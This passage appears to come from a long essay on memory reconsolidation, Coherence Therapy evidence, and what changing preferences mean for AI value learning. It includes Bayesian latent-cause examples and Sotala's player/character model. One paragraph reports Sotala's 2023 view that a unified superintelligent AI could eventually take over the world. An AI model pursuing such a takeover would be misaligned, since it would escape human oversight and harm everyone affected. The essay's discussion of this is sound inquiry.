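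In Schiller's experiment, the shock square had appeared without a shock on 10 of 16 training trials, so one more such trial was hardly a surprise. Yet Schiller reported that the memory had changed. Ecker can explain this, because he thinks that a ten-minute pause after a reminder creates a mismatch, and that the pause matters only for that reason. But Chalkia and colleagues used the same training schedule, reminder and pause, and their participants' fear came back. A difference in mismatch can't easily explain different results from nearly identical procedures.

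Researchers can test the appeal to boundary conditions if they commit to the conditions in advance. Sevenster and colleagues made this easier by proposing a sign of destabilisation that does not depend on whether the memory later changes. But Chalkia and colleagues argue that searching for boundary conditions is premature until an independent, well-powered study reproduces the original effect.

It is also unclear what kind of surprise the theory requires. Ecker, Hulley and Ticic (2015), in *Minding the findings*, write that the person must experience something "saliently novel or discrepant" compared with what they expect. But *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* cites animal and human studies in which a new setting prevented the old memory from changing. In one study, new information entered people's memories only if they received the reminder in the place where they had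 first learned the material. A good theory should explain why a surprising outcome might allow a memory to change when a surprising place prevents it.

### When does new learning replace the old?

Gershman, Monfils, Norman and Niv proposed such a theory in 2017. They suggest that animals and people attribute their experiences to hidden, or latent, causes. When something unexpected happens, the learner estimates whether a familiar cause or a new one produced it. If a familiar cause seems more likely, the learner revises the old memory; otherwise, the learner forms a new memory and leaves the old one mostly intact.

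On this view, ordinary extinction fails to erase fear because the learner attributes a long run of tones without shocks to a new cause. A single reminder followed by a pause gives the learner time to attribute one missing shock to the old cause, so later safe trials revise the old memory too. The theory also explains why a new setting might prevent revision, since a change of setting is good evidence of a new cause.

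Suppose a man believes that people respond with hostility when he speaks confidently, and one day they are friendly. Before they respond, he gives a probability of 0.9 to the old cause (the kind of people he has always known) and 0.1 to a new one. He thinks a friendly response has a probability of 0.05 under the old cause and 0.5 under the new one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the old cause was at work is now

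(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.045 / 0.095 ≈ 0.47.

A new cause is slightly more likely than the old one, so he will mostly learn that these people are an exception. If he had given friendliness a probability of 0.2 under the old cause, the probability of the old cause would be 0.18 / 0.23, or about 0.78, and he would mostly revise the old belief.

In the model, a memory changes more when the outcome is more surprising under the old cause and when the old cause is more likely to be responsible. Multiplying the surprise by this probability therefore gives a rough measure of the revision. The table shows the result for several versions of the man's belief, with the other numbers unchanged.

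| Probability of friendliness under the old cause | Probability that the old cause was at work | Surprise under the old cause | Revision of the old belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The man learns little from a mild surprise, and what he learns from an extreme one is mostly about something else. *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders*, a report on a randomised experiment, likewise says that large prediction errors tend to create new memories and leave the old ones in place.

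This is a problem for the book, whose method relies on stark contradictions. A client whose belief allows no exceptions may set aside a vivid counterexample as a special case, like the client who discounts a therapist's understanding because the therapist is paid. On this model, a therapist should sometimes begin with a less dramatic counterexample.

The model also suggests another reason juxtaposition might work. Pairing the two beliefs, often in the same remembered scene, makes it harder to assign them to different situations. If this raised the man's initial probability for the old cause from 0.9 to 0.98, that probability would still be about 0.83 after the stark contradiction. So the pairing could matter more than the size of the surprise. This is only a conjecture, because the model was built partly to explain the effect that Chalkia and colleagues failed to find.

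### Does therapy work this way?

Lane and colleagues propose that reconsolidation explains change in behavioural, cognitive behavioural, emotion-focused and psychodynamic therapy. They argue that in each therapy the patient reactivates an old memory, has a new emotional experience that becomes part of that memory, and then practises new behaviour in many settings. They treat memories of events, general beliefs and emotional responses as one linked structure, so a therapist can start with any of the three and change the others.

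Ecker and colleagues welcomed Lane and colleagues' proposal but thought it left out the essential step, in which the client perceives a mismatch between the world and what the schema predicts. Lane and colleagues hold that every retrieval makes a memory unstable, and Ecker and colleagues reply that experiments have already disproved this. They also deny that emotional arousal is necessary, since researchers have found the mismatch requirement even with emotionally neutral memories, such as pairs of syllables. In therapy, they say, strong emotion shows that the client has reactivated an emotional belief, but the mismatch is what lets the belief change. The disagreement affects what a therapist should do, because an intense new emotion could be enough if Lane and colleagues are right, whereas Ecker and colleagues think the client must perceive the mismatch.

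In *Let's be skeptical about reconsolidation and emotional arousal in therapy*, Patihis (2015) doubts both versions. The basic experiments removed animals' fear of electric shocks, which tells us little about the rich personal memories discussed in therapy. Memories can probably change in several ways, and nobody knows whether the mechanism from those experiments operates in any of the therapies that Lane and colleagues discuss. Patihis adds that cognitive behavioural therapy works for many conditions without aiming for high emotional arousal.

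Other commentaries on Lane and colleagues offer different explanations for the same improvements. Natali Moyal and colleagues think patients may mainly learn better ways to regulate their emotions, and they point out that most people with a specific phobia remember no event that started it. This objection is weaker against Ecker, because the schemas he describes can be general beliefs with no remembered origin. Antonio and Juan Pascual-Leone describe an experiment in which trauma survivors wrote about either their own trauma or an invented one. Both groups improved about equally, and more than a control group. An invented story might still activate a real schema, but the result makes it less likely that people must revisit the original memory to get better.

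Sotala considers the link between the therapy and reconsolidation plausible but speculative, which seems right. The therapy could work even if the link is wrong, since Ecker and Hulley developed their method before they connected it to reconsolidation.

Ecker relies heavily on cases for clinical evidence. He lists 29 kinds of problem that he or his colleagues have seen disappear, from fidgeting to hallucinations, and refers to a bibliography of published examples. Such cases show that some clients improved, but not how many failed to, or how many would have improved with another therapist or with none. Only a trial that randomly assigns clients to treatments can show this. Even a successful trial of Coherence Therapy would not show why the therapy worked. To test the mechanism, researchers could give two groups the same beliefs and counterevidence, but have only one group experience them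 together.

Ecker thinks his three markers of erasure show that reconsolidation has occurred, because it is the only kind of change in the brain known to produce them. He also proposes that any therapy with these results must have included the steps of reactivation, mismatch and new learning, even if neither therapist nor client noticed. But someone who already knows that a case succeeded can probably find a mismatch somewhere in the transcript. His proposal would be more convincing if independent raters looked for these steps without knowing the outcomes, and their ratings predicted which clients recovered.

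The absence of fear is also weak evidence that a memory has been erased. In Chalkia and colleagues' study, participants responded almost equally to the shock square and the safe one by the end of extinction, but their fear was back a day later. Ecker's much stricter requirement that the change last for many months rules out many temporary improvements. But a change could also last that long because a new memory reliably outcompetes the old one, or because the person no longer encounters the old triggers. Either explanation fits Jason's six contented years as a teacher as well as erasure does.

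A better test would try to bring the old reaction back. *Imagine yourself as a little girl…* tests imagery rescripting this way. In this treatment, people imagine a painful childhood scene with a better ending. Afterward, participants listened to scenes of criticism in the familiar treatment room, in an unfamiliar room, and again after hearing the worst moment of the memory. But the researchers inferred surprise from a rise in skin conductance instead of asking participants whether the new ending had surprised them. Skin conductance also rises when people are afraid or moved, so even a lasting benefit would not show that prediction mismatch had caused it.

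## What would this mean for the stability of human preferences?

Whether or not the brain erases old emotional beliefs, some clients in these cases stopped wanting things they had wanted for years. If the cases are accurate, some preferences that look like settled traits are strategies that each depend on a prediction. Such a preference should last until something contradicts the prediction, and may disappear soon afterward.

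The strategy often keeps a person from experiences that would contradict it. In the transcript in Sotala's *Book summary*, when Richard imagines himself being confident, his first words are "Now they hate me". A man who expects this stays silent, so he never finds out how his colleagues would respond. His preference for silence can look very stable even if a few good meetings would end it.

### Preferences as strategies

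Sotala gives a minor example from his own life in *Subagents, trauma and rationality*. He did not learn to tie his shoelaces as a child, so he wore shoes without laces. When not knowing how became embarrassing, he developed a preference for such shoes and an identity to go with it. Both lasted well into adulthood. Learning would have been easy, but asking someone to teach him would also have been embarrassing. He doubts that forgetting the reason for his preference would have weakened it. Forgetting might even have made things worse, because he would no longer have known that the identity was an excuse. Eventually he found a video on teaching children to tie their laces.

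In a more serious case from the book, Ted kept failing so that his father would admit fault, and he changed once he realised this would never work.

We can write the inference as a rough formula. A strategy is worth keeping while

(p₁ − p₀) × V > C

where p₁ is the probability the person gives, perhaps unconsciously, to getting the outcome they want if they follow the strategy, p₀ is the probability if they don't, V is how much the outcome matters to them, and C is what the strategy costs. Suppose Richard thinks he has a 95 percent chance of avoiding hatred if he doubts himself and a 20 percent chance if he speaks confidently. If avoiding hatred is worth 10 to him and the self-doubt costs 3, the benefit is 7.5 and he should keep doubting himself. If he then learns that confident speech leaves him a 90 percent chance, the benefit falls to 0.5 and the strategy is no longer worth its cost.

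These numbers are made up, and the brain may not calculate anything like this. But the formula shows that different changes can end a preference. For Richard, p₀ rose because he had been wrong about other people. For Ted, p₁ fell because he had been wrong about what his failures could achieve. For Sotala, p₀ rose when he learned to tie his laces, which didn't require any of his earlier beliefs to be false.

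Tómas, the client who discounted his therapist's understanding because the therapist was paid, wanted someone important in his life to understand him. He may have been right that nobody did. If so, there was no false prediction to correct, and Sotala thinks it would have been valid for him to want that understanding.

Eby replied that memories hold evaluations as well as predictions, and that people can relearn both. In Eby's view, the brain uses learned rules to generate the feeling of being understood, and Tómas had learned that only certain people's understanding counts. If he unlearned that rule, he would no longer need anyone in particular to understand him. In the formula, V would fall while the probabilities stayed the same.

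If Eby is right, a preference can disappear even when every factual belief behind it is true. Some evaluations imply predictions. For example, Tómas's rule implies that a therapist's understanding will feel empty, and a session where it didn't would count against the rule. But it is hard to see what experience could contradict the judgement that cruelty is bad. Anyone using a technique that could change such evaluations would need some standard other than contradiction by experience for deciding which ones to change.

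### The player and the character

In January 2020 Sotala developed these ideas into a two-layer model of human values. He borrowed its terms from the blogger Sarah Constantin, who compares the mind to games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where a player first designs a character and then has to act with that character's abilities. In her analogy, the player determines what a person notices, likes and finds rewarding, and the character is everything the person consciously experiences. If a task is unimportant to the player's strategy, the character experiences this as forgetting to do it. Constantin thinks people can only infer the player's strategy from patterns in their own behaviour and feelings.

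In Sotala's analogy, the player is the brain's general learning process, and the character is the set of emotional responses, tastes and identities it has arrived at so far. He cites *Unlocking the Emotional Brain* as evidence that traits which seem fixed can change, since Richard's learning process removed what was blocking his confidence once it received evidence that confidence was less dangerous than predicted. Sotala later said the analogy is misleading in one respect, because the player keeps redesigning the character. For example, many people's values change after they have their first child.

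The book supports only part of this model. Its cases suggest that people can lose the learned beliefs behind a trait, but they don't suggest that a single deeper process is pursuing its own goals. One commenter also pointed out that coping strategies are not hidden as the player is supposed to be, because people can query them for predictions, as Richard did when he imagined speaking up. The commenter preferred Sotala's multiagent model, in which such strategies exist alongside the person's idea of who they are.

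### Which values should an AI learn?

Sotala used the two-layer model to criticise a research agenda by Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who wants to synthesise a person's preferences into something an AI could follow. Sotala objected that the whole plan concerns the character. It does include preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous or more consistent. But someone may want to be generous because the learning process has learned that people admire generosity, and may want to be consistent because consistency supports their identity as a logical thinker.

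They also disagreed about a survey of Americans from around 1950. When interviewers first asked whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36 percent agreed, and 66 percent then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When the question about American journalists came first, 90 percent agreed, and 73 percent then supported the same freedom for communist journalists. Armstrong concluded that people's values on such questions are underdetermined. Sotala agrees that human values are underdetermined, but does not think the survey shows it. He regards political opinions as strategies for serving deeper values, and thinks the order of the questions changed which information people considered, and so which strategy they chose, but not their deeper values.

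The survey measured only opinions, so its results can't distinguish between these readings. A third explanation, which doesn't need a hidden player, is that people who have just claimed a freedom for their own side find it awkward to deny it to the other side. Fairness would then be one of their conscious values, and the order of the questions would affect whether they thought of it.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for lessons about AI safety, asked whether a model based only on the character would be wrong. He said that people get to decide which values they want, and that as a character he did not much care what the player wanted. Sotala answered with a deliberately silly example. Suppose you want as much cheesecake as possible to exist. You feel generally unsafe, and part of your brain has associated cheesecake with safety, so it predicts that enough cheesecake would make you feel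 safe. An AI extracts your conscious values and fills the world with cheesecake. You feel less happy than you expected, and your elaborate theories about why cheesecake is the best use of atoms start to feel hollow.

This is a good reason not to build an AI that takes stated wishes at face value, but a weaker reason to favour the player, because the disappointment is a conscious experience too. Byrnes could favour the character and still want an AI to warn him that cheesecake won't make him feel safe.

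It is also unclear what siding with the player would involve. Sotala considered several lists of what the player might be pursuing. One school of therapy names nine feelings that people try to avoid, including feeling alone, helpless or worthless. In clients with lifelong low self-esteem, Eby found three fears: being bad, being incompetent, and being selfish or irresponsible. Self-determination theory, a mainstream theory of motivation, proposes needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others. But if the player's only goal were to have good feelings and avoid bad ones, manipulating the brain directly would satisfy it best. The learning process also affects when such feelings arise, for instance by producing guilt that pushes a person towards a goal.

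Sotala concluded that the player may not have anything we could call values, any more than a neuron "values" firing. If it does have values, they could be even less defined and more changeable than the character's. He suspected that what people call human values combines parts of both the player and the character, and admitted he was confused.

One reader suggested satisfying both layers by giving people pleasure and fulfilling their other preferences. Sotala doubted this would work, because people who get the job they always wanted are often satisfied only briefly before they want something else. He had also found ways to make himself happy but not bothered to use them. If he is right, fulfilling a preference can end it, just as contradicting a prediction can.

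### Values that outlast their origins

Before he wrote about the player and the character, Sotala proposed a more definite account in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016). It uses a distinction from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards. A reward is what an agent receives, while the value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. Sotala suggested that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that people come to value these situations for their own sake. The good or bad feeling attached to a concept represents at least part of the brain's estimate of future reward. These feelings can spread to related situations. For example, someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, and later become anxious about any situation where they might be invited to one.

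In the later model's terms, these concepts belong to the character, and the sources of reward are closer to the player. The earlier paper calls the concepts a person's values, but by 2020 Sotala doubted that the things we intuitively consider our values really are our values.

The paper also distinguishes instrumental values, which lose their appeal once they no longer lead to the original reward, from intrinsic values, which persist without it. The inference about disconfirmed predictions applies only to instrumental values. Suppose a woman took up the violin to win her mother's approval, and then learns that her mother will never approve. She may stop playing, or she may keep playing because she has come to love it. The paper gives no way to tell in advance which kind of value she has. If we call her preference a strategy only after she has stopped playing, the claim that strategies end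 when their predictions fail is true by definition.

### How deep can the change go?

Byrnes also questioned how much of the system can change. He would distinguish the cortex, which learns and understands the world, from older structures beneath it. Circuits in these older structures calculate how angry or guilty to feel, using inputs such as pain, hunger and the cortex's current expectations. Byrnes expects only the inputs to change, not the calculations. But the cortex is a dominant input, because it is the older circuits' only source of information about things like being in debt or having just been promoted.

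This suggests another reason why bad predictions last. If the cortex predicts fear, the amygdala produces fear, and the fear then registers as proof that the prediction was right. Such a prediction could survive without avoidance, even in someone who faced the feared situation every week, because the fear would seem to confirm it each time.

In a later post, *Inner alignment in the brain*, Byrnes is less sure that the older circuits are fixed. He is certain that the cortex learns, and he tentatively assumes that the older reactions can change too. For example, the reaction to spiders might weaken if a feeling of safety follows it within three seconds. If only the cortex learns, a person who gets over a fear of spiders may have learned to calm down as soon as the reaction starts, and the reaction itself would remain. A preference that had disappeared might then return if the newer learning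 failed, as fear often does after extinction.

If Byrnes is right about the older circuits, preferences can drift only within limits, since people will go on disliking pain. Ideas such as fairness and virtue can change more, because in his view the older circuits cannot have any built-in connection to them.

### Preferences that depend on context

Sotala kept using these ideas in later posts that LessWrong lists under *Memory Reconsolidation*, including *Beliefs as emotional strategies* (April 2021) and *Solving the problem of needing to give a talk* (September 2025). In the second, he had agreed to give a talk but drifted into other activities whenever he tried to prepare it. He traced this to a memory of standing unprepared in front of an audience, feeling helpless and worthless. He also remembered talks that had gone well. When someone invited him, the good memories were active and he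 said yes. When he sat down to write and had no ideas, the situation resembled the bad talk, and he wanted to run away.

His preference changed although he had received no new evidence about talks. He needed to combine the two sets of memories and notice that the difference between them was preparation. People can therefore change their minds only because the context has changed, and a preference that disappears in one setting may remain in another.

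In 2023 Sotala used this view to respond to an argument that any complex mind, including an AI, will have too much internal conflict to pursue a single goal. He agreed that the conflict is real. Hunger, tiredness and fear change which subagents have priority, and in a society that punishes some trait, people can benefit from suppressing it while keeping the desire to express it when nobody will object. But people still largely act as if they had unified goals, and he thinks therapy and some kinds of meditation can make them more unified. The argument made him think it less likely that the first superintelligent AI would take over the world, but he was not much reassured, because he thought AIs could become far more unified than humans and that one would eventually succeed.

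Elsewhere Sotala describes ethics partly as a negotiation between a person's subagents. The subagents need principles that stop whichever one is temporarily in control, such as when the person is afraid, from doing things the others would immediately reverse. A preference that many subagents support for different reasons should be more stable than one that depends on a single prediction.

### Mistaken, or only changed?

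A preference can disappear after a prediction fails without having been a mistake. It is reasonable to call Richard's a mistake, because he was wrong about how people would react and had no other reason to doubt himself. But Sotala's preference in shoes suited someone who could not tie laces. The 2016 paper gives an example from American law, which once granted landowners everything above their land without limit, until aeroplanes made this impractical and Congress opened the airways to the public. The old rule had done little harm before anyone could fly.

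Ted's case is harder because he could reasonably have gone on wanting his father to admit fault, even after learning that failing would not make him do so. Bovens (2021), in *Self-Management*, discusses Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes and then speaks badly of them. Depending on the version of the fable, the fox changes his tastes, his beliefs or the way he frames the situation. His failure shows that he cannot have the grapes, but not that they are sour. Similarly, what Ted learned gave him a good reason to stop failing, but as Sotala notes, it did not make his judgement of his circumstances any less correct.

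A person may also have a choice about which preference to give up, as in the example of the talk. Sotala could have worked on his fear of feeling worthless in front of an audience. He would still have wanted to give a good talk, because he values his own growth and other people's time. Or he could have worked on his need to keep promises, and then comfortably cancelled. He thought this would have been worse, since giving good talks is usually better than declining every frightening opportunity. He had to rely on his other values to judge this, because the technique might have worked equally well on either feeling.

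People's later endorsement of a change is limited evidence that the change was good. Eby says that after a successful change, clients often find it strange that the problem ever bothered them, as Richard did. He calls this "change amnesia" and considers it a good sign that the change will last. But people who can no longer understand their old view are poor judges of whether it had any merit, and someone who had lost a good preference might feel just as satisfied.

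Asking people beforehand avoids this problem. The 2016 paper proposes that an AI should change a person's values only in directions that their current values endorse. But current values may rest on the prediction in doubt, and Richard's schema would presumably have led him to object to becoming more confident. The paper also notes that the result may depend on the order in which people think about their dilemmas. If deciding one dilemma weakens the losing intuitions, those intuitions will count for less in the next. Two people who start with the same values could then end up with different ones, even though both approved of each change.

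We also need to know which prediction a preference depended on. A reader asked Sotala how he could tell that his emotional explanations were correct rather than just-so stories. He answered that many beliefs interact with one another, so one cannot isolate a single belief and observe what happens when it changes. For one of these explanations, the best argument he could offer was to imagine it and see whether it resonates. This is weak evidence, because a false explanation can resonate too.

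Jason's change is easier to justify, because he already wanted to stop changing careers when he came to therapy, and the teachers he admired were real counterexamples to his belief. If Tómas stopped wanting anyone to understand him, there might be no false belief to explain the change, and his later contentment would show only that he had adapted.
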